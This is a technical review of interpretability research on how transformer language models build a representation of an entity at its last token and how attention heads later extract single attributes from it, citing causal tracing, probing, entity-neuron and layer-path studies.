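# How language models store an entity once and read many attributes from it

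## Background: entities, attributes and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Much of that text states facts, and a network that has learned to predict it can usually finish the sentence "The capital of France is", as well as sentences about France's currency, main language and continent. Researchers call this ability factual recall, and they divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the musician Miles Davis as an example. He is the subject, "plays the instrument" is the relation, and "trumpet" is the attribute, which the paper calls the object.

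The four questions about France share a subject but differ in their relation. There are two rival pictures of how a model handles such questions. In the separate-entries picture, the network stores one answer for each pair of subject and relation, so (France, capital) is as unrelated to (France, currency) as it is to (Japan, capital). Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use this picture in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, describing models as databases of mappings such as (George Washington, birth year) to 1732. They prove that a very small model can store a complete table of these mappings if its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

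In the shared-state picture, the network forms one internal vector (a list of numbers) for France. The vector carries many attributes at once, and many different parts of the network, called "readers", each extract one kind of attribute from it.

Suppose a model must handle 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Storing a separate entry for each pair of entity and relation takes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 entries. Using a shared state for each entity takes 1,000 entity codes and 20 readers, or 1,020 items. Adding a twenty-first relation requires 1,000 more entries with separate storage but only one more reader with shared states, provided that the codes already contain the information the new reader extracts.

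This count makes the shared state look more compact than it is, because a code is much bigger than a table entry. If every relation has 1,000 possible answers, picking one takes about 10 bits. The table then holds about 200,000 bits, and so do the codes, at 200 bits for each of 1,000 entities. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, make the comparison exact for N subjects and R relations whose facts are random, so that no pattern in the data can save space. In their lookup-table construction, the part of the network that looks up facts has a width proportional to N × R. In their shared-code construction, a selector of width proportional to R × log N is enough. For 1,000 entities and 20 relations, ignoring constant factors, that is 20,000 units against about 200. They add that the total number of parameters is similar, since the shared-code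 construction stores the facts in the codes instead.

Compactness does not determine which arrangement a model will learn. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the links of a graph, one pair of symbols at a time. The models learned codes that reflected the layout of the whole graph, even when a plain list of links would have been just as compact.

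### What should happen if each picture is right

The two pictures lead to different expectations about three kinds of test.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude received four prompts about France, on its capital, language, continent and currency. In each, the researchers replaced the internal vector for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. They argue that the edit would have affected at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports the same test on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, where the swap was less reliable. It made the expected answer the model's top answer in 76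 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The France result is evidence against separate copies of the country, but it is weaker evidence against a table of separate answers. Looking up an answer in such a table would still require a key such as (France, capital). If one vector supplies the "France" half of every key, replacing that vector will change all four answers. A sharper test is to change only part of the vector. If the vector already carries the currency, it should be possible to replace the currency without changing the capital. A vector that merely identifies France has no currency component to replace. Ravfogel and colleagues ran this test on a one-layer model that they had trained on random facts. When they altered an attribute, the model's answer for that relation changed to match, and its answers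 for the other relations stayed stable. Their evidence for large pretrained models is correlational, as they acknowledge.

The second kind of test concerns a new relation. If entity codes hold their attributes in a common format, a reader fitted on eight musicians should also return the right instrument for a ninth, which a lookup table of the eight could not do. Hernandez and colleagues fitted readers on eight examples each for 47 relations. For 48% of the relations, the reader gave the model's own answer for most of the other subjects. This result is mixed, and it does not quite test a new relation, because the models could already answer these questions. It shows how a model retrieves an answer it has learned, but not how easily it could learn a new one. Ravfogel and colleagues instead froze the selector in their small model and wrote new random facts into the entity codes. The selector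 retrieved a substantial share of them without retraining, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

Reversed questions, such as "Paris is the capital of which country?", separate the pictures less cleanly. On the separate-entries picture, an entry that leads from (France, capital) to Paris does not work in reverse, so a model needs another entry for Paris. On the shared-state picture, the prediction depends on the kind of state. If the vector for France is like a file on France, a question that mentions only Paris does not retrieve it, and the answer has to come from the file on Paris. But if the codes are more like positions on a map, the link should work in both directions. In the simplest geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues define, the strength of a link is the dot product of two codes, which is the same in either order. In practice, they found it important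 on large graphs to train on every link in both directions to avoid the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail on "B is A". A failure on reversed questions is therefore compatible with a shared file and counts mainly against the map.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the name "Pietro Mennea", which becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The paper studies two models, GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28.

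At each token position, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Ignoring some rescaling, the vector after a layer is the vector before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network). Anything an early layer adds is available to every later layer, unless something in between cancels it.

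Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text, transforms the vectors there, sums them in proportion to those weights and adds the result to the vector at the position being updated. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

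A position can take information only from itself and from earlier positions. This has two consequences for entities. At "Miles" the model has no access to "Davis", so the last token of a name is the earliest place where a vector can reflect the whole name. And in a sentence that begins "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes the vectors at the name without access to the words that follow. Whatever those vectors contain about Davis, the model cannot have picked it to suit the question. (In "The instrument played by Miles Davis is" the relation comes earlier, and the argument does not apply.)

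*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of how these parts work together on the sentence "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two into a single feature for the person, which triggers other features associated with it in the weights, such as playing basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head then carries the information needed for the prediction to the last position. Geva and colleagues describe a similar sequence from experiments on real models, in which early MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at the last token of the name.

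Under this account, the two pictures can also be combined. The MLP step looks up information in stored weights, much as in the separate-entries picture, but its key is the person alone, and it puts what it retrieves into one vector that the model can use to answer any later question. A model could thus keep its facts as associations in its weights and still use a shared state whenever it processes a name. In a running model, the pictures differ in whether the attributes gather in the entity's vector before the model selects one of them.

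### Tools for examining internal vectors

Of the ways to inspect an intermediate vector, the logit lens takes the least computation. A researcher multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped at that layer, and looks at which tokens score highest. The method assumes that vectors mean the same thing at every layer, and in early layers its output is often uninterpretable. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers used for the France swap, corrects for differences between layers. It estimates how a small change to a vector at a given layer would alter the model's present and later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction in that layer's vector space for each word in the vocabulary.

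A probe is a small model, often a single matrix, that a researcher trains to predict some property from internal vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one probe per relation to predict the first token of the right answer from the vector at the last token of an entity's name. On facts from T-REx, a benchmark that links Wikipedia text to a database, the probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in three models. Always guessing the most common answer was right 14–18% of the time.

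Other tools intervene in the computation. To block attention, researchers set chosen attention weights to zero, so that one position can't take information from another, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. In an activation swap, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, they replace all or part of an internal vector with its counterpart from a run on another input, then run the remaining layers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use an additive version in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. They record how the vectors change when one entity replaces another in a question, then add that change to the vectors for a question about a different relation.

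A successful probe shows that a vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may take the same information from another position or from another direction in the same vector, and may contain nothing that extracts it as the probe does. Anthropic compares such a vector to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several entities in one text, found by probing that the vectors at one entity's tokens also hold information about the previous entity. The study then had to test whether the model uses this information or whether it is "merely an epiphenomenon".

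*Verbalizable Representations* gives an example of information that can be read from a model but that the model doesn't use for some tasks. The researchers gave Claude several tasks involving a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of them. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

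A probe's direction can also consist mostly of components that have little effect on the model's answer. In the same paper, the researchers built probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as a country that a question implies without naming, and split each probe into a part along the Jacobian lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the word directions at their original values.

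Swaps are better evidence of use than probes, but they can also mislead. An edited vector may be unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the answer can then change for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each transferred change with one recorded for a different replacement entity and, in some tests, with random changes. A failed swap is also hard to interpret. When swapping number words had no effect in the Anthropic test, the model might have been handling small integers in some other way, or the researchers might have been editing the wrong direction.

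## How the representation of an entity is built at its last token

During enrichment, the model combines the pieces of a name into a representation that identifies one entity, and adds what it learned about that entity in training. Researchers largely agree that both happen at the last token of the name, in the early and middle layers, but disagree about how the network does it and whether a small part of the network is responsible for each entity.

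### Causal tracing

The early evidence for the role of the last token came from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors the model starts from). This obscures the subject, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one vector from the first run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on. The effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer with that vector restored, minus its probability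 with the noise alone.

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer there.

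They then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored a clean vector while freezing the MLP outputs above it at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers mostly kept it. An early vector therefore helps because the MLP layers above it process it, and most of that processing is complete by the middle layers. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

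From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP layer in the middle range takes in a vector encoding the subject and adds stored properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers then copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that a network could store a fact equally well in any of these middle layers.

Causal tracing locates facts less precisely than this account suggests. To trace MLP layers, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, so a peak at one layer reflects the effect of restoring the whole group. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses a window of five layers by default and ten in one example. The same study showed that editing weights in layers other than those identified by tracing can also change a stored fact. A layer that can restore an answer may therefore not be the only place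 where the model stores the fact, or the best place to edit it.

### Joining the pieces of a name

At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the model starts with a vector for "Jordan", a name that many people share. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, recalls an athlete's sport from their name. They used prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

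For two-token names, Nanda and colleagues reduced the computation to a short sequence. Attention layers 0 and 1 add the first token's vector to the second's. MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the sum, and after layer 6 a linear probe can read the sport from the result. The model still recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes after they switched off MLP layer 1 and all the later attention layers in this stage.

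The MLP layers are necessary because adding two vectors does not identify a person. If the model read attributes only by multiplying the sum by a matrix, the score for basketball would be one number for "Michael" plus another for "Jordan". "Jordan" would then add the same amount to the score of every person named Jordan. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer removes this restriction. Suppose a neuron adds 1 if "Michael" is present and 1 if "Jordan" is present, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero whenever the total is negative. It outputs 0.5 when both names are present and zero when only one is. The neuron's output weights can then add anything the network associates with that pair.

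In Beckmann's idealised account, a single MLP layer can do all of this, and its second matrix stores the associations. But real networks represent many more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a pair such as "Michael" and "Jordan" usually corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. Beckmann points out that the second matrix can still store associations in this case, but between directions in the vector space instead of individual neurons.

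*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives similar evidence for the division of labour in another model, GPT-J. Causal tracing showed a strong effect from the earliest attention layers at the last subject token. The paper suggests that this probably reflects the model recognising the name and grouping its pieces. But freezing the attention outputs at that token did not change the measurements of factual recall. On this evidence, attention assembles the name and has little direct part in recalling facts about it.

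### What the early MLP layers add

*Fact Finding* tracked a single attribute that the researchers already knew to look for. Geva and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's stored information about a subject is present in the vector at the subject's last token. They applied the logit lens to this vector and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They also used a text-search method to collect Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, split them into tokens and removed the common ones. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear among the remaining Wikipedia tokens. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

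In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate at the last token of a subject's name rises through the layers to nearly 50%. It stays well below that at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the prompt. The starting embeddings contain only part of this information. Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gives a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, while using only the best-scoring token of the name gives 19.3% and 28.6%.

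To find out which part of the network adds the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, which would take a rate of 50% down to about 6%, not much above what the averaged embeddings give. Zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

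The fall from cancelling attention is smaller than one might expect if attention has to join the pieces of the name. Geva and colleagues don't explain why, but there are two likely reasons. Attention layers outside the ten cancelled ones can still bring in the earlier pieces, and for some names the last token alone carries a good deal of information about the subject. Part of the 88% fall may be general damage from removing ten layers, but cancelling attention over as many layers did far less harm, which is hard to explain unless the MLP layers supply most of the attributes.

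These results place the centre of recall in earlier layers than Meng and colleagues had proposed. Geva and colleagues conclude that the network stores factual associations in its early MLP layers as well as its middle ones.

### What the attributes rate leaves out

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Some of the rise in the attributes rate could therefore come from vectors becoming easier to read in vocabulary terms without gaining information. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

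The comparison with Wikipedia is also loose, because a token counts if it occurs in text about the subject, whether or not it is a fact about them. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate could count these related words as attributes if they occur in the retrieved paragraphs. It also misses anything the vector holds in a form that does not resemble a word, and much of what the model later uses. In the cases where an attention layer later retrieved the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens ranked from the subject's vector, far outside the top 50.

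The attributes rate is thus a rough sign that the vector now holds a lot of information about the subject. In a separate test, Geva and colleagues found evidence that the model needs this information. When they gave the later attention layers early versions of the vectors at the subject's tokens, from before enrichment was complete, the share of questions for which those layers retrieved the right answer fell by up to half.

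### Features for known and unknown entities

When a model has learned nothing about a name, the vector at the name's last token also appears to reflect this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each direction represents one recognisable feature.

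"Do I Know This Entity?" tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For every direction, it computed the difference between how often the direction was active at the last token of known names and of unknown ones. In the smaller model, the largest difference rose through the layers and peaked around layer 9. The best directions worked across all four kinds of entity. One is active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

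These directions affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the internal vectors of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the known-entity direction to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model made up an answer instead of refusing. The changes were large, about twice the usual length of the vector, but they compared them with equally large changes along random directions. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

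The directions also affect factual recall. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name's last token made later attention heads attend less to that token, even when the name was a known one, and adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect. So at least two later computations, the decision to refuse and the step that retrieves an attribute, depend on whether the model has recognised the entity, which is a simple form of fan-out. The same direction works for songs and for cities, so it is not tied to any particular fact.

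### Is there a neuron for each entity?

It is much less clear how the MLP layers turn a name into facts than where they do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues tried to explain the five MLP layers of their reduced model neuron by neuron and, by their own account, failed. They tested the hypothesis that the lower layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, like a hash, which the higher layers look up. Such a code would carry no information about an athlete's sport, so a probe for sport on the lower layers should do no better than chance on athletes it has not seen. Instead, the probe improved steadily through those layers.

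They also measured how much more strongly each neuron responded to "Michael Jordan" than to names that share one half of it, such as "Keith Jordan" or "Michael Smith". The neurons that write the sport into the vector were already receiving inputs specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining. Nanda and colleagues found no single layer or small set of neurons that held the facts. They suspect that there is little more to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help anyone predict that George Brett played baseball. A network that has to memorise such facts therefore has no pattern to organise them by, and nothing pushes it to store them in a way that people can read. They caution that they studied only one attribute, and that 1,500 facts are few compared with five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

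Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, reached a more hopeful result by looking for neurons that identify an entity, whatever the fact. They call these neurons entity cells, after the idea in neuroscience that a single "grandmother cell" might respond to one familiar person. For each of 200 popular entities they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as *z*, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts in units of its standard deviation there. A neuron's score was then

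(mean of *z* across the entity's prompts)² ÷ (standard deviation of *z* across those prompts).

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, and one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 scores 12. The score is thus higher for neurons that respond strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Yona and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron for each entity as that entity's candidate cell. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, although the ranking covered all 28 layers.

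Such a ranking has a top neuron for every entity, even if none of the neurons matters, so the evidence that they do comes from two interventions. To suppress a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. Suppressing Barack Obama's cell reduced the model's recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression likewise caused a large loss for the matching entity without a general breakdown.

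To activate a cell, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities. They then set that one neuron to a value taken from the missing entity. They tested 109 questions for which the model, given the real name, ranked the first token of a right answer among its five most likely next tokens. With the right cell active, the model did this for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% with either the average vector alone or another entity's cell. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, from nine settings that went up to 200 times the natural difference from the average, and they acknowledge that this may make the result look better than a fixed setting would.

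Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that a cell stands for the entity rather than one string of letters. But some different entities share a cell, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair the longer name ends in the shorter one, so some cells probably respond in part to the last word.

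The pattern is also much weaker in other models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but the results for Qwen3-8B were less clear. In four models from other developers, between 33 and 40 cells passed the suppression test. Activating those cells worked for 23 of 37 entities in OLMo-7B, for 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, and for only 5 of 40 in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

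### Recall spread over many layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* by studying whole layers. They tested which layers must process an entity's vector before the model can give one particular fact about it, using 2,000 prompts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They treated the tokens of a name as a unit, so their results do not separate the last token from the others.

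They first find the layer where the model finishes building the entity's representation. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they take the entity's vector at one layer and copy it over the entity's vectors at all later layers, so that those layers can't add to it. They then look for the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German". On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen3.

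The second step finds which of the layers up to that point are necessary. Hochman and colleagues send the Merkel vector through only some of the layers. At the layers they skip, they insert vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Starting from the embeddings, they repeatedly skip as many layers as they can without changing the answer. In their illustrative example, jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but going to layer 4 and then to layer 8 produces "German". They call the resulting set of layers a minimal attribute-computation path.

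The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen3, counting the embedding as a step. So the model usually had to process an entity in several layers before a fact became available, as Nanda and colleagues had found for sports. In Llama, 33.1% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen3. The average path skipped 0.7 layers in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen3, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen3 better than Llama.

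To look for redundancy, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end so early. In about 80% of cases in Llama and 83% in Qwen3, they found a different path to the same answer, usually longer and ending about ten layers deeper. This shows that deeper layers can do the same work, but Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use these other paths when nobody intervenes. They say the paths may be left over from training.

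They suggest that the need for several steps also explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit can succeed at any layer the computation has to pass through, even if the network doesn't store the fact there.

### Whether both results can hold

The two papers test different parts of the process, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. An entity cell identifies the entity, and later layers can act on its output. A path covers everything up to the point where one attribute is ready, including the layers that retrieve it. A single neuron in layer 2 could easily signal "Obama" while several later layers respond by adding his party, birthplace and wife. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as giving access to distributed factual circuits. Activating a cell in an early layer still lets the later layers do their usual work, so the success of that test does not show that the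 neuron stores any of the facts.

Redundancy is harder to reconcile with the suppression test. If deeper layers can usually recover a fact by another route, switching off one early neuron should not erase most of what a model can recall about Obama. Part of the explanation may be that Yona and colleagues scaled the neuron by −3 instead of just switching it off, which made it write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength. This could mislead the later layers, including any that might otherwise have compensated. The test therefore shows that the neuron has a large and specific influence on recall, but not that recall depends on it in normal use.

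The models also differ. Entity cells are clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test, and weak in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which they did test. Some networks may use single neurons to identify popular entities while others use many neurons for each entity. Running the path search on Qwen2.5-7B for the 131 entities whose cells passed, and checking whether the paths go through the cells' layers, would do much to settle this.

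Entity cells give limited support to the idea of one shared representation. They suggest that, at least in one model, different questions about Obama start from the same internal signal. But as with the France swap, the model could still store each answer separately and use that signal only to identify the entity when looking up an answer by entity and attribute.

The path results complicate the picture of a single vector that is finished at some layer and then read by the rest of the network. The vector at the end of a path was clearly necessary. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it, and every later version of it, with the Gates version, the model lost the right answer in over 99% of cases. But it was often not enough. When they supplied only this final vector to the later layers and made everything before it counterfactual, the model failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen3.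 In those cases, later tokens had also taken information from earlier versions of the entity's vector. Different facts also became available at different layers, a few as late as layer 15 or 20.

The attributes gather at the entity's own tokens, as the shared-state picture requires. But they arrive at different layers, and parts of the network start reading them before the last ones have arrived. An "entity representation" is therefore the vector at a layer the researcher chooses, and that choice affects which facts a test will find.

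## How attention heads take one attribute out of the representation

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a transformer has to predict "Apple" at the last token, "by". The information it has retrieved about Beats Music is several tokens earlier, at "Music", so attention heads have to carry information from there to "by". In GPT-2 XL, according to Geva and colleagues, one neuron in layer 20 adds a vector at "Music" whose highest-scoring words include "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software".

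Geva and colleagues propose that this happens in two steps. In the early layers, attention brings information about the relation from "owned" to the last position, "by". In later layers, heads at "by" attend to the subject and write the requested attribute into the vector there.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head uses separate weights for deciding where to look and what to copy. Let x₁ to xₙ be the vectors at the n positions of the prompt, with xₙ at "by". The head multiplies xₙ by a matrix Q and each xⱼ by a matrix K, which gives short vectors with k entries each, and then compares them:

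score of position j = (xₙQ) · (xⱼK) ÷ √k

It turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of position j = exp(score j) ÷ [exp(score 1) + … + exp(score n)]

Suppose each word of the prompt is one token, and a head gives "Music" a score of 3 and the other four words a score of 1. The weight on "Music" is then about 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 4 × 2.7), or 65%. What the head copies depends on another matrix, W:

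output = weight 1 × x₁W + … + weight n × xₙW

W is the same for every prompt, so the question can change only the scale of what the head copies from "Music". A question about ownership can make the head copy more strongly than a question about the founding date does, but it can't make the head copy a different attribute.

A model can select an attribute in two ways. The relation can control which heads attend to the subject, with different heads copying different attributes. Or the heads can copy several attributes whatever the question is, and another mechanism can favour the right one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the first way can work. One of their constructions has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation. Another needs only two heads per layer, and its number of layers grows logarithmically with the number of relations. Evidence from trained models shows a mixture of the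 two ways.

### Blocking the path to the subject

Geva and colleagues tested their two-step account by blocking attention from the last position to chosen tokens. They used about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Information that can't pass in one layer may pass in the next, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

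Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% (for example, from 50% to 20%). Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and did so in earlier layers. The relation tokens had their effect first whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first. When Geva and colleagues let the last position in GPT-2 attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last. With any other subject token, the probability typically fell by 50–100%.

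Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject. Many of the prompts start with the subject, and GPT-like models do much worse when the last position can't attend to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. With the first token left visible, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most about 40%. Both effects were still clear and came in the same order.

The method can also miss information that has already moved to other tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the tokens "is" and "owned" can attend to "Music" in early layers and pass some of its information to "by", even if "by" can't attend to "Music" directly.

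Geva and colleagues also analyzed the Beats Music prompt without blocking anything. They multiplied each vector by the gradient of the score for "Apple", which estimates how much that position contributes to the answer at that layer. "Owned" mattered only in the first few layers. The subject's tokens mattered until much later, and across the whole dataset they mattered until about two-thirds of the way through the network. By the last layer, almost all of the contribution came from "by".

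The relation words seem to need very little processing. Geva and colleagues replaced the vectors that later attention layers read at the non-subject tokens with versions from earlier in the model. Attention still retrieved the answer for 59% of prompts with the vectors from after the first layer, but for 5% with the raw embeddings.

### What attention writes at the last position

These experiments show that the model needs access to the subject, but they don't show that attention carries over the attribute itself. The heads might carry only the identity of Beats Music, and later MLP layers might look up its owner. To check, Geva and colleagues multiplied the total output of each attention layer at the last position by the unembedding matrix. If the top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event.

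At least one extraction event occurred for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. The average prompt had about two extracting layers, so more than one layer often writes the same answer. MLP layers at the last position also produced the answer for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 and 41% in GPT-J. Attention is therefore the main way an attribute reaches the last position, but not the only one.

Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered the share of GPT-2 prompts with an extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to all the other tokens lowered it to 31.5%. When the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the share was 44.4%, so these two positions alone account for about two-thirds of the extraction in GPT-2. In GPT-J the same restriction lowered the share from 76.7% to 34.8%, less than half its original value, so the explanation that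 a relation at one position queries an entity at another is less complete for that model.

As the previous section noted, an answer such as "Apple" ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, but it ranked first after attention. Copying the vector would not raise one attribute above hundreds of other candidates, so the heads must do some selecting. The change in rank may overstate how much they select, because the subject's vector could hold the owner clearly in a direction that the unembedding does not pick up. A head that translated this direction into the word "Apple" would produce the same jump in rank.

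### Facts stored in the heads

Geva and colleagues found evidence against a strict separation between what an entity's vector stores and what a head does. In the shared-state picture, a head that reads owners should work the same way for every company, because everything specific to Beats Music would be in the Beats Music vector.

Multiplying a head's copying matrix W on both sides by the model's word embeddings gives a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each row shows what the head would write if it attended to a position containing only that token's embedding. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among the top ten entries in the row for one of the subject's tokens. For "iPod Classic", head 3 in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings involved 150 heads in GPT-2, mostly in the upper half of the network.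 Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest mappings covered hundreds of associations across several relations.

If such a head holds the pair (iPod, Apple) in its weights, it stores part of the fact as well as reading it out. Learning a new product would then mean changing the heads as well as the product's own vector. The count in the background section, where a new relation requires just one more reader, would no longer hold.

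However, the table can't distinguish a head that stores the pair (iPod, Apple) from one that copies company names from any vector. A token's embedding already contains some attributes, so if the embedding for "iPod" has an "Apple" component, the copying head would also produce the pair. The table also covers only raw embeddings, whereas in a running model the head receives an enriched vector.

Some of the mappings look more like guesses than facts. One head in layer 31 maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "Hiro" to "Japanese". A rule like this doesn't require a representation of the person, so it works fairly well even for someone the model has never encountered. Withholding enrichment cut extraction by up to half, so the model does not rely on such rules alone, but a considerable part of extraction survived.

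### Adding up partial answers

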